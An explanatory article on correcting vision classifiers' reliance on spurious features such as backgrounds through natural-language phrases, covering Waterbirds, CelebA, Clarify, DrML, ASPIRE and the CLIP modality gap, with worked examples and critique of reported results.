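# Correcting vision models in plain language: how a model can be told to ignore a feature, and what can go wrong

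## What does it mean to tell a vision model to ignore a feature?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers make one by collecting labeled pictures and adjusting the network's parameters until its answers match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which part of a picture should determine the answer, and classifiers often come to rely on something that merely accompanies the object, such as the trees behind a bird. Since at least 2017, researchers have tried to correct vision models with words. A person types a short correction phrase ("ignore the trees"), and software has to work out which pixels, training images or numbers inside the network the phrase refers to. Researchers call this step grounding. A helper model, which is a second network trained on images and text together, usually performs it.

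A spurious feature, such as the forest behind a land bird, often appears with a label in the training data but doesn't make that label correct. A core feature, such as the bird's shape, does make it correct. Researchers in the field say a model has a misconception when it systematically relies on a spurious feature, though the term doesn't imply that the model has beliefs.

### Land birds, water birds and the scenery behind them

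The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it from a collection of bird photographs that includes an exact outline of every bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or forest (bamboo or broadleaf). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on forest. The remaining 5% of each group got the opposite background.

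Combining label and background gives four groups. The paper reports the total number of training images (4,795) and the size of the smallest group. The other counts below are estimates based on the 95% split.

| Group | Training images | A rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird in forest | about 3,500 | right |
| Landbird on water | about 180 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,060 | right |
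| Waterbird in forest | 56 | wrong |

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images. The rule "forest means landbird" is already right on 95% of them, and a background is easier to recognise than a bird's anatomy. Only about 240 images push the network towards using the bird itself, and a large network can memorise that many. The results from Sagawa and colleagues fit this account. When they stopped ordinary training after one pass through the data, the classifier scored 93.8% on average but 6.7% on its worst group, close to what the background rule alone would give. When they let training run to the end, the classifier got every training image right, including all 56 waterbirds in forests, but scored only 60.0% on its worst group when tested on new images.

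That fully trained classifier had an average accuracy of 97.3%, which on its own would suggest an excellent model. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group in the average by its share of the training data, and waterbirds in forests make up 1.2% of that data, so a classifier that got every one of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, so good results on other groups can't raise it. Measuring it reliably requires a test set with plenty of the rare combinations, so in the Waterbirds test set each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Average and worst-group accuracy also differ widely on unedited photographs. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, a hair-colour classifier scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Blond men, the smallest group in CelebA, make up 1,387 of the 162,770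 training images.

A harder version of the dataset removes the exceptions. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, call it Waterbirds-100% and the original Waterbirds-95%. Because bird and background match perfectly in the training data, the labels fit bird classification and landscape classification equally well. When Petryk and colleagues relabelled the test images by background, an ordinary network trained on the bird labels classified the backgrounds with 86.75% accuracy. (They weight the four groups equally, so their averages are not directly comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues.) More training on such data cannot settle which task is intended, so that information has to come from outside the data, and a sentence is an easy way to supply it.

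The Waterbirds dataset also has flaws. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that three species labeled "waterbird" are land birds. It also reports that most of the training methods it compared lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of species in the smallest group changed, so a good score may hold only for the species originally in that group. Researchers still use the dataset and the measure because both help show when a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

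Before researchers tried correcting models with language, they usually relied on group labels. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error of whichever group is currently worst, rather than the average error, so the 56 atypical pictures count as much as the 3,500 typical ones. Sagawa and colleagues combined it with a strong penalty against memorising and got 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training with the same penalty. Last-layer retraining, the method of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), freezes the network and refits only its final layer on a small set of images in which background and label are not correlated. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) built on this method, examined architecture and pre-training, and reported 97% worst-group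 accuracy on Waterbirds.

To get those results, Group DRO needs a background label for every training image, and last-layer retraining needs a set of images that someone has prepared so that the background doesn't predict the class. A correction phrase is an attempt to supply the same information in one remark.

### How a phrase finds its pictures

Most methods in this field depend on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Both lists have the same length, so a picture and a sentence become points in the same space. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes, each training step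 takes a batch of N pictures with their N texts and computes all N × N similarities. It then adjusts both networks to raise the N similarities of true pairs and lower all the others.

The similarity in question is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists), and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 when u and v point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

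Real embeddings hold hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The phrase "forest" has the embedding (0, 2), a photograph of a warbler among trees has (3, 4), and a photograph of a gull over the sea has (12, 5). For the warbler, the dot product with "forest" is 3 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8 and the lengths are 5 and 2, so the cosine is 8 / (5 × 2) = 0.80. For the gull, the dot product is 10 and the lengths are 13 and 2, so the cosine is 10 / (13 × 2), or about 0.38. The gull has the larger dot product only because its embedding is longer. CLIP avoids this problem by first scaling every embedding to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. A threshold of, say, 0.6 then separates forest pictures from the rest without anyone having to label the backgrounds.

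CLIP can also classify images without further training, by embedding a phrase for each category and picking the one nearest to the picture. On Waterbirds, Petryk and colleagues found that CLIP often did worse than an ordinarily trained network, which they attributed to how rarely the concepts "landbird" and "waterbird" occur on the web. In *Clarify*, a system that turns a user's phrase into a reweighting of the training images, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) list 92.2% average but only 36.6% worst-group accuracy for one version of CLIP with only the class names as prompts. Helping another classifier is an easier task for CLIP, because it only has to recognise a forest or a bird, and the specialised classifier can make the fine distinctions.

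Large vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, have improved a lot since CLIP, but there are still reasons to correct small classifiers in 2026. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) point to medicine and manufacturing, where small models run on little computing power and engineers have many established methods for explaining their outputs. One of their examples is a classifier of knee X-rays that had learned to use a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. They also argue that large models fall short on robustness and explainability, but this is now the weakest part of their argument, since it cites work from 2021 and 2024 and their own experiments used GPT-4o. Their points about computing power and explanation methods depend much less on how capable large models have become. Their own method uses a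 large model to help correct the small one, which still performs the task.

### One picture at a time, or one idea for all

The older way to correct a vision model is image by image. An expert looks at an explanation of each prediction, typically a saliency map (a map of how much each part of the image contributed to the output), and marks the regions the model should ignore. Koebler and colleagues consider this too slow for highly specialised people such as doctors. Early verbal feedback to vision models was also given one image at a time. In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, Ling and Fidler (2017) had people criticise individual captions ("There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat") and converted the criticism into rewards for a captioning model. The model gained 1.1 points on a combined score of about 107, compared with the same training without feedback.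 In *Guide Me*, Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues (2018) fed one-line hints into a frozen network that assigns a category to every pixel. A single hint raised the network's mean overlap with the correct regions from 30.5% to 36.5%, but the effect did not carry over to other images.

Feedback on a concept such as "forest" applies to some 3,500 pictures of landbirds at once, and to pictures the person has never seen. Lee and colleagues argue for this kind of feedback because people are practised at talking in general terms, and because addressing the idea behind the errors should take far less supervision. But it is less precise than a mark drawn on an X-ray, which identifies exact pixels, because what "forest" covers depends on where the helper model places the word.

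A phrase can also be negative, naming what the model should ignore ("ignore the trees"), or positive, naming what it should use ("look at the bird"). Lee and colleagues argue for the negative form because much of what people know about recognising things is tacit, so a user will find it easier to point out a few failures of an otherwise good model than to list everything it should use. But someone has to notice a failure before writing a negative phrase. Petryk and colleagues use positive phrases like "a photo of a bird", which anyone who knows the dataset's purpose can write without first finding a failure.

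Some early evidence suggests that the negative form carries less information. Rupprecht and colleagues compared hints to find a missing object with hints to remove a wrong one. With the guide at the same place in the network, "find" hints raised the overlap score from 30.5% to 35.97%, while "remove" hints raised it only to 32.56%. They attribute this to "remove" hints not specifying what should replace the object. Their network had 182 categories to choose from, so the result does not apply directly to a choice between two kinds of bird, where excluding one answer leaves the other. It does apply to features, because a classifier that may no longer use trees can turn to the bird or equally to the colour of the light or anything else that still correlates with the label.

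On Waterbirds-100%, the positive phrase can also select the task. Petryk and colleagues kept the training images and labels the same but replaced the bird phrases with "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape". The classifier became better at recognizing backgrounds, and its worst-group accuracy on that task rose by 7.32 points from 72.90%. A user who wanted to classify scenery could use the same method, and nothing in the data indicates that the bird is the right choice.

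### Four things "ignore" can mean

A person who tells a vision model to "ignore the trees" rarely has in mind a test for whether the model has done so. At least four such tests are in use, and they give different results.

- The output has no sensitivity to the pixels that show the trees. If one nudges those pixels slightly, nothing happens; mathematically, the gradient of the output with respect to them is zero.
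- The model performs equally well with and without trees. Its accuracy on landbirds in forests matches its accuracy on landbirds over water, and likewise for waterbirds.
- The embedding holds no linear trace of the trees. There is no direction in embedding space along which pictures with trees lie, on average, further out than pictures without them.
- The output stays the same when the trees are swapped for something else and the bird remains as it was.

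A toy classifier shows how these can differ. Its embedding consists of two numbers: b, which is +1 for a typical landbird and −1 for a typical waterbird, and f, which is +1 for a forest background and −1 for water. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the two, and a positive sum means "landbird".

| Picture | Score b + 2f | Score 2b + f | Score b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird in forest | 3 | 3 | 1 |
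| Landbird on water | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waterbird on water | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Waterbird in forest | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The uncorrected model's score is b + 2f, which gets both rare groups wrong. Changing the score to 2b + f gets all four groups right, so the model passes the test of equal performance. It still fails the swap test, because changing the background moves the score by 2. This can change the answer when the bird is unclear. A blurred landbird with b at only 0.3 scores 1.6 in a forest and counts as a landbird, but scores −0.4 over water and counts as a waterbird. Accuracy can also be equal across backgrounds when the model gets different birds wrong on each. If a model misses ten landbirds out of a hundred in forests, and ten others when the same hundred appear over water, it is 90% accurate both times but changes its answer on twenty birds.

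The score b passes the swap test and the test of equal performance. It fails the test for a linear trace because f is still in the embedding, although the final layer gives it no weight. Last-layer retraining has this effect by construction, since it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. A network can also fail to use a feature that it has learned and should use. *Last Layer Re-Training* describes classifiers that had 0% accuracy on test images where the usual correlation did not hold, even though their embeddings contained the core features in decodable form. On Waterbirds, networks that relied on the background had learned the features of the birds almost as well as networks trained on data without that correlation. Finding a feature in the embedding is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it.

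A model may still use the background even if its embedding has no linear trace of it. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 for every forest picture, +1 for half the water pictures and −1 for the other half. The number averages 0 for both backgrounds, so it has no linear trace of the background, but a later layer can recover the background perfectly by taking the absolute value.

Pixel sensitivity can mislead in a similar way. If a classifier answers "landbird" whenever more than half of the picture is green, then in a picture that is 90% green, a slight change to any one pixel doesn't alter the answer, so the gradient is zero everywhere. Yet replacing the forest with a lake would change the answer. The measure also assumes that the feature has its own pixels. Petryk and colleagues, whose attention guidance penalises gradients outside the region that a phrase picks out, say their method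 cannot help when the feature to be ignored overlaps with that region, such as when a model judges a person's age and race is the confounding factor.

Each way of correcting a model targets one of these meanings and may not affect the others. Attention guidance targets pixel sensitivity, and projection, which deletes a direction from the embedding, targets the linear trace. Group DRO and last-layer retraining aim for equal performance, but Koebler and colleagues object that they do so regardless of which features produce it. The swap is closest to what most people would mean by "ignore", since it changes only the scenery and keeps the bird the same. It is also the hardest test to run. Waterbirds allows it because each bird comes with an outline, so someone can paste it onto a new background. For the blond men in CelebA, the spurious feature is the person's gender, and replacing the background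 wouldn't change that.

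## How can one phrase correct a whole training set?

Clarify, the system by Lee and colleagues, replaces the background labels that Group DRO needs with a word or two from the user. The user writes the phrase after looking at some of the classifier's mistakes, and CLIP then applies it to all training images of one class.

### From a phrase to a retrained classifier

The user starts with a trained classifier and a validation set, which is a collection of labelled images not used in training. The Clarify interface displays one class at a time, with the images the classifier got right on the left and the ones it got wrong on the right. Lee and colleagues give the example of a toy classifier that should tell squares from ovals but relies on colour. For the square class, blue squares appear on the left and red ones on the right. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images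 that have ____ in it", in this case with "red".

CLIP computes the similarity between "red" and each validation image of the class, and the interface moves the images that score above a threshold to one side. Sometimes CLIP matches the word poorly, so red squares end up on both sides, and the user can try "crimson" or "red square" instead. If the split is clean but the errors fall evenly on both sides, colour is not the problem, and the user has to look for another cause.

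The interface also gives each phrase an error score, 2 × (A − 0.5), where A is the best accuracy the phrase can reach as a predictor of the classifier's mistakes. The software finds A by trying different thresholds, with the right images as a group counting as much as the wrong ones. Suppose a class has 200 images that the classifier got right and 50 that it got wrong. If the best threshold has 45 of the 50 wrong images above it and 180 of the 200 right ones below it, the phrase sorts 90% of each group correctly, so A is 0.9 and the score is 0.8. A phrase unrelated to the errors scores close to 0.

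The session produces a triple (c, T, τ), consisting of a class c, a phrase T and a threshold τ, such as waterbird, "forest" and 0.6. The software applies it to the training images of class c. D> is the set of images whose similarity to T exceeds τ, and D≤ is the rest. The software then retrains the classifier's last layer to minimise

max( L(D>), L(D≤) )

where L is the average loss over a subset. The loss for an image is a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability.

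Suppose the class has 1,000 training images. The classifier has a loss of 0.10 on each of 950 images and 1.50 on each of the other 50. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is (950 × 0.10 + 50 × 1.50) / 1,000 = 0.17, much closer to 0.10 than to 1.50. Clarify minimises the larger of the two subsets' losses, which is 1.50. Suppose a change to the last layer would cut the loss on the 50 images to 1.00 but raise it on the 950 to 0.15. The change is worse for ordinary training, because the average rises to about 0.19, but better for Clarify, because the maximum falls to 1.00. Lee and colleagues also tried a version that gives the two subsets equal weight, so each of the 50 images counts 19 times as much as each of the 950.

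The formula treats the two subsets alike, so the user doesn't have to say which one the classifier fails on. For waterbirds, "water" should split the pictures in nearly the same way as "forest", so either word would work. But each triple covers only one class, so splitting the waterbirds doesn't directly help with landbirds over water. Training also has to include images of the other classes, because a classifier trained on waterbirds alone could reach zero loss by labeling everything a waterbird. Only the last layer changes, so the embedding still contains information about the forest, as it does after last-layer retraining.

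Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) had already tried general verbal corrections on text classifiers. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, they wrote conditional statements such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". One part of their system judges whether a statement applies to a text, and another uses the statement in making the prediction. Between one and seven such patches raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on different subsets of a sentiment dataset. Matching the effect of a small set of patches with labelled examples could take as many as 100. These patches are applied to each new text, whereas a Clarify phrase is used only in retraining, after which the classifier needs neither the phrase nor CLIP's text network.

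### What 26 people achieved in under three minutes

To test whether people without expertise could write useful phrases, Lee and colleagues recruited 26 native English speakers with some programming experience through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. After a short tutorial, each person worked on the class with the highest error rate in Waterbirds and in CelebA, taking 2.7 minutes per dataset on average. By comparison, annotators in an earlier study that Lee and colleagues cite needed 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits carefully.

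Each classifier in the study is a frozen CLIP image network (a ResNet-50) with one trainable layer on top. All figures below are percentages.

| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Ordinary training, classes weighted equally | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Clarify, mean of 26 non-experts | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
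| Clarify, best non-expert | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

On Waterbirds, the typical participant raised worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points but lowered average accuracy by 11.9 points. Landbirds must have lost accuracy too, because waterbirds make up only about 23% of the pictures. Even if waterbird accuracy had fallen from 100% to 69.8%, the average would have dropped by only 7 points. Worst-group accuracy also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points. If it followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the participants ended up below the 63.4% of ordinary training. But the best participant did better than Group DRO on both worst-group and average accuracy, without any background labels.

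The CelebA gain is much larger, but part of it doesn't come from the phrases. Blond people are a minority in that dataset, and giving both hair-colour classes equal weight raises worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 65.8% without any feedback. The phrases account for at most the remaining 18 points, which is still a substantial gain, with almost no loss in average accuracy compared with equal weighting.

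The results for non-experts use each person's best phrase, the one whose retrained classifier had the highest worst-group accuracy. Lee and colleagues do not say whether they measured this on validation or test images. Choosing the phrase on test images would inflate the results, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. Choosing it on validation images would avoid this problem but still require group labels for those images, which a phrase is meant to make unnecessary. A user without group labels would have to pick the phrase by its error score, which is the rule the paper's appendix gives for retraining.

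Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 17.1% in worst-group accuracy, but they name no baseline, and no single row of their results table produces this figure. Across the two datasets, the gain averages 29.5 points compared with ordinary training and 19.6 compared with equal class weights. An earlier workshop version, *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, reports 7.3%. Results for ordinary training also vary widely. On Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues list both their own result of 63.4% and a result of 7.9% from other researchers who used the same frozen network. Figures for each dataset, with a named baseline, are therefore more informative than any average gain.

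Better pre-training of the frozen network removed most of the problem with backgrounds in Waterbirds but none of the problem with blond men in CelebA. With a larger version of CLIP (ViT-L/14), ordinary training already reached 79.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds, and a phrase from one of Clarify's authors raised this only to 81.8%. RoboShot, an automatic method that adjusts CLIP's own predictions and uses no labelled images, reached 45.2% with the same network, so nearly all of Clarify's lead over it came from the labelled training data. On CelebA, the larger network didn't help ordinary training, which scored 25.7% on the worst group, but an author's phrase raised this to 88.8%.

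### Looking for misconceptions in ImageNet

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one known spurious feature, but ImageNet has 1,000 categories and no existing list of misconceptions, so Lee and colleagues compiled one themselves. They first dropped categories where the classifier was almost always right or almost always wrong. For the rest, one program captioned the images and another extracted up to 50 keywords per category. The researchers then reviewed the 100 categories whose keywords had the highest error scores, with the ten best keywords shown as suggestions.

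They found 31 misconceptions. In the category "sliding door", the classifier recognised doors inside buildings but missed every sliding door on a car. Other examples were terrapins in ponds and bikinis on groups of people. Each phrase divides its category into an easy and a hard subset. Retraining with all 31 phrases, and no new images, raised average accuracy on the hard subsets from 21.1% to 28.7%, but overall accuracy fell by 0.2%. On a validation set of 50,000 images, that drop is about 100 images, so the retrained classifier lost more correct answers elsewhere than it gained on the hard subsets. Whether that's a good trade depends on how much the hard subsets matter to the classifier's users.

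The measurement is flawed, however, because Lee and colleagues scored the retrained classifier on the same validation images whose errors they had looked at when writing the phrases. Each category has only 50 of these images. Suppose the original classifier gets 4 of 20 hard images right, partly through bad luck. Any retrained classifier that differs from it in small random ways will tend to do better on those 20, whether or not the phrase names something real. Choosing the best of many keywords and thresholds on so few images makes such a chance improvement more likely.

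A check on ImageNet-V2, a separately collected test set for the same categories, partly answers the objection. The uncorrected classifier did worse on the hard subset in 25 of the 31 categories. If the phrases had only fitted chance patterns in the validation images, it should have done worse in about half, so most of the misconceptions are probably real. But the check did not test the corrected classifier, so it does not show how much of the 7.6-point gain would appear on new images.

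### Can software find the phrase by itself?

A person has to look through pages of errors to write a phrase, and automated discovery is meant to save that effort. Lee and colleagues compared their phrases with those from Bias-to-Text, a 2023 method by Kim and colleagues. Bias-to-Text captions the images that a classifier misclassified and extracts keywords from the captions. It then scores each keyword by its CLIP similarity to the misclassified images minus its similarity to the correctly classified ones. Lee and colleagues took the top keyword for each of their 31 categories and retrained the classifier with the same procedure as before.

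| Source of the phrases | Hard subset before retraining | Hard subset after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | 21.1% | 28.7% |
| Bias-to-Text | 45.2% | 44.3% |

The error rates before retraining show how well each approach finds weaknesses. The classifier was wrong about four times in five on the subsets that the human phrases picked out, and a little more than half the time on those that the automatic keywords picked out. Some keywords restated the category, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. Others matched very few images, such as "street lamp" for the category "spotlight", which matched only one. But the comparison is biased towards the human phrases, because it covers only categories where people had already found something, and those people had a list of machine-made keywords to start from. Bias-to-Text also had to use its top-ranked keyword, although lower-ranked ones sometimes marked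 harder subsets. For bighorn sheep, for example, the keyword "sheep" matched nine images, and the classifier got all nine wrong.

Reweighting a category along an arbitrary keyword and retraining did not raise accuracy on the subset with that keyword, so retraining does not produce the gain seen with Clarify for every phrase. The comparison is an imperfect control, because a subset that starts at 21.1% accuracy is likely to owe more of its low score to chance than one that starts at 45.2%, and so to improve more on retraining whatever the phrase.

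The more recent *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) has users choose from concepts already in the model, so they don't have to invent a phrase or guess which pictures it will match. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a list of named concepts, then computes the class from those scores alone. Users read through the list for Waterbirds and flag any concept that looks misleading, and retraining then teaches the model to do without the flagged concepts.

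Because the concepts have names, a language model can also flag the spurious ones, and the same work uses GPT-3.5-turbo to do so. The prompt defines a concept as spurious if it is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object and correlates with the label only because of bias in the dataset. This definition works for birds and scenery, but it would fail on CelebA, where a beard is a physical attribute of the person and still shouldn't affect a judgement about hair colour.

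### Sentences in place of missing pictures

Reweighting works only when the training set contains exceptions. In Waterbirds-100%, every waterbird is on water, so "forest" picks out no waterbirds and the hard subset is empty. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) supplies the missing examples as sentences. Its method, DrML, relies on CLIP's embedding space, which images and text share. A classifier that takes the embedding of a photograph can therefore also train on the embedding of "a photo of a gull in a bamboo forest", labelled "waterbird".

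DrML first uses sentences to find errors. Zhang and colleagues list attributes (species, places), combine them into many sentences, and feed these to a classifier trained only on pictures. On Waterbirds, they used the sentences to predict an accuracy of 32.6% for waterbirds on land, and the accuracy measured on real photographs was 32.3%. Adding "ocean" to a sentence raised the predicted probability of "waterbird" by 0.31 on average, which shows that the classifier relies on backgrounds and requires no test images to detect.

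Such predictions are sometimes badly wrong. In a test with simple coloured shapes, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier only on orange triangles and green squares. The sentences predicted 50.4% accuracy on pink triangles, but the classifier got 98.6% of them right. An engineer who trusted that prediction would have tried to fix an error that didn't exist.

To correct the classifier, Zhang and colleagues write more sentences about the combinations where it fails and continue training it on them, using the same settings they would use for pictures. The table shows percent accuracy on real photographs. JTT ("just train twice") trains a first classifier, then gives extra weight to the images that classifier got wrong.

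| Group | Before correction | After training on sentences | Sentences only, no pictures | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 32.3 | 55.6 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 73.7 |
| Landbird on water | 65.2 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 95.5 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| Landbird on land | 99.8 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 94.4 |

Gaining 23 points on the worst group, with almost no loss on the common ones, is a good result for a correction made with some generated text. Zhang and colleagues state that their method outperforms JTT and performs similarly to Group DRO. That holds for three of the four groups, but on waterbirds on land, the group the correction is meant to help, JTT is 3 points better and Group DRO is 18 points better.

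Perhaps the most surprising result is in the column for sentences alone, where a classifier that had never trained on a photograph of a bird did as well on the worst group as one trained on thousands of photographs and then on sentences. Whoever writes the sentences decides which birds appear with which backgrounds, so the link between the two never gets into the training data. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could also use this freedom to strengthen a racial or gender bias by training on biased sentences.

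### The gap between text and image embeddings

It is not obvious that this should work, because CLIP's training pulls a photograph towards its caption but doesn't place the two at the same point. All image embeddings lie in one region of the space and all text embeddings in another, and researchers call the distance between the regions the modality gap. For a photograph with embedding x and its caption with embedding y, the gap is g = x − y. CLIP embeddings have length 1, so two at right angles are only 1.41 apart. Zhang and colleagues measured an average gap of 1.18 on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

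The gap does little harm because it is nearly the same everywhere. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the gap over each class of object, its length was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and its direction had a cosine of 0.94 with the overall average. The gap is also at right angles to the directions in which pictures differ from one another. A linear classifier gives a photograph the score w · x, where w is its list of weights, and gives the caption the score w · y = w · x − w · g. If w is at right angles to g, then w · g is zero and the two scores are the same.

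Training tends to produce such weights. Pictures do not differ along g, so a weight in that direction can't help tell them apart, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks it to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers that minimise a squared error with this penalty, assuming the gap is exactly constant and exactly at right angles. Real gaps come close to this but vary from one picture to the next. The cosine between a single pair's gap and the average gap was only 0.70.

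Subtracting averages corrects the remaining difference. During training, the classifier receives each image embedding minus the mean image embedding, and later it receives each text embedding minus the mean text embedding.

| Item | Raw embedding | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a waterbird | (3, 5) | (1, 0) |
| Photograph of a landbird | (1, 5) | (−1, 0) |
| Sentence about a waterbird | (1.5, 1) | (1, 0) |
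| Sentence about a landbird | (−0.5, 1) | (−1, 0) |

A classifier trained on the raw photographs might label an input "waterbird" whenever its first number is above 2. Both sentences fall below 2, so it would label both "landbird". The mean of the photographs is (2, 5) and the mean of the sentences is (0.5, 1). Subtracting each mean from its own group gives each sentence the same numbers as its photograph.

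On MS-COCO, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on photographs to detect 80 kinds of object. Its F1 score, a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms, was 67.9% on photographs and 54.3% on captions. Subtracting the means raised the score on captions to 61.7% and barely changed the score on photographs. The classifier also gave matching answers for a photograph and its caption 96.4% of the time, but a classifier with random weights did so 86.4% of the time, so the F1 scores are more informative.

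Subtracting means has a weakness, because a mean also depends on the mix of subjects in the examples. If three quarters of the photographs in the small example were landbirds, their mean would be (1.5, 5) and the centred waterbird would be at (1.5, 0), half a unit away from its sentence. Sentences written for a correction are likely to have a different mix from the training pictures, since they deliberately describe the rare combinations.

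*Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) finds that the gap is still substantial in SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, and reports that it significantly affects caption quality. Subtracting the means reduces the gap there too, while adding random noise to the text embeddings, another common remedy, made little difference to which captions the system retrieved. *TextME* (2026) estimates the two means from unrelated samples, so it doesn't need matching pairs. It trains only on centred text and then applies the result to other kinds of data. Neither paper corrects classifiers, but both rely on DrML's assumption that a constant shift removes most of the difference between the embedding of a description and that of the thing it describes.

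DrML worked only with classifiers built on CLIP's embeddings, and someone had to write the list of attributes. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) addresses both limits by using CLIP as a proxy for classifiers built on other networks and asking a large language model for the attributes. In *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025), a language model also writes the training text. The classifier trains first on image embeddings and then on weighted descriptions of each class. This follows DrML's approach, but the descriptions are used to improve classification in general, and the user no longer specifies what the model is getting wrong.

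Zhang and colleagues say their method can't easily diagnose features that are hard to put into words, such as texture and an object's orientation. A picture can show these features directly.

### Pictures with the feature taken out

Image editing and image generation offer another way to make the missing examples. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2023), in *ASPIRE*, start from an ImageNet category called "dog sled". Most of its training pictures also contain dogs, and classifiers trained on them fail to recognise a sled that has no dog in front of it. The obvious fix is to ask an image generator for "a dog sled without a dog". According to Ghosh and colleagues, this often produces a sled with dogs, because image generators tend to ignore negation and have learned the same association as the classifier. Their system therefore removes the dogs from existing pictures first. It works in six steps:

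1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way, and take a sample of the training images that it classifies correctly, since these probably contain the spurious feature.
2. Write a caption for each image with a captioning model, such as "A man with two dogs and a sled in the snow".
3. Have GPT-4 extract the objects (man, dogs) and the background (snow) from the caption, leave out the sled because it is the label, and propose a contrasting background (desert).
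4. Remove one object at a time, or replace the background, and run the classifier on the edited image. If its answer becomes wrong, record what was removed as a suspected spurious feature.
5. Adapt the image generator Stable Diffusion to the edited images that belong to the most frequent suspects, and generate more images like them.
6. Add the generated images to the training set and retrain.

Removing an object takes three models, run in sequence. The first uses the word "dogs" to find a box around the dogs, the second traces their outline, and the third fills the hole with plausible snow. Step 5 adapts the generator to keep the new pictures close to the dataset's style, because pictures in a different style could make the classifier worse.

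Step 4 runs a swap test on one image at a time. The test gives strong evidence of what the classifier depends on, provided the editing changes nothing else. If removing the dogs also blurs the sled's runners, the classifier may fail because of the blur, and the system will wrongly attribute the failure to the dogs. The test also doesn't show whether a feature ought to matter. Ghosh and colleagues leave that to the rule in step 3, which treats everything in the caption except the label as potentially spurious. They expect occasional mistakes to drop out because only the most frequently flagged features count.

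Across four datasets and nine existing training methods, they report that the generated images improve worst-group accuracy by between 1% and 38%. The range is wide partly because some classifiers start with more room to improve. With ordinary training, their classifier scored 74.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 12.6% on the worst group of Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 categories that each have several spurious features. Starting accuracy also differs between studies of the same dataset. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues measured 63.4% and Zhang and colleagues 32.3%, so Clarify, DrML and ASPIRE can't be ranked by their published gains.

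The words in ASPIRE come from a captioning model and GPT-4, and no person says what the classifier should ignore. A user who already knew the answer could type "dogs" and skip the search in steps 2 to 4, though the images would still need editing. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) involves a person, called the "teacher", after the images have been altered. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) The system generates altered versions of training images and shows each one next to its original, and the teacher decides whether to add the altered image to the training set.

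The work tests several teachers. A human teacher clicks one of two options. A "counterfactual analyzer" uses a mask with +1 on the pixels that should matter and −1 on the rest, multiplies it by the size of the change at each pixel, and decides by the sign of the total. If the bird changes by 40 units and the background by 100, the total is −60, so the edit counts as mainly a change to the background. Most of the experiments use an "oracle", a network trained on data without the artificial correlation. An engineer correcting a model's real misconception wouldn't have such data, so those experiments show what near-perfect feedback could achieve rather than what people achieve in practice.

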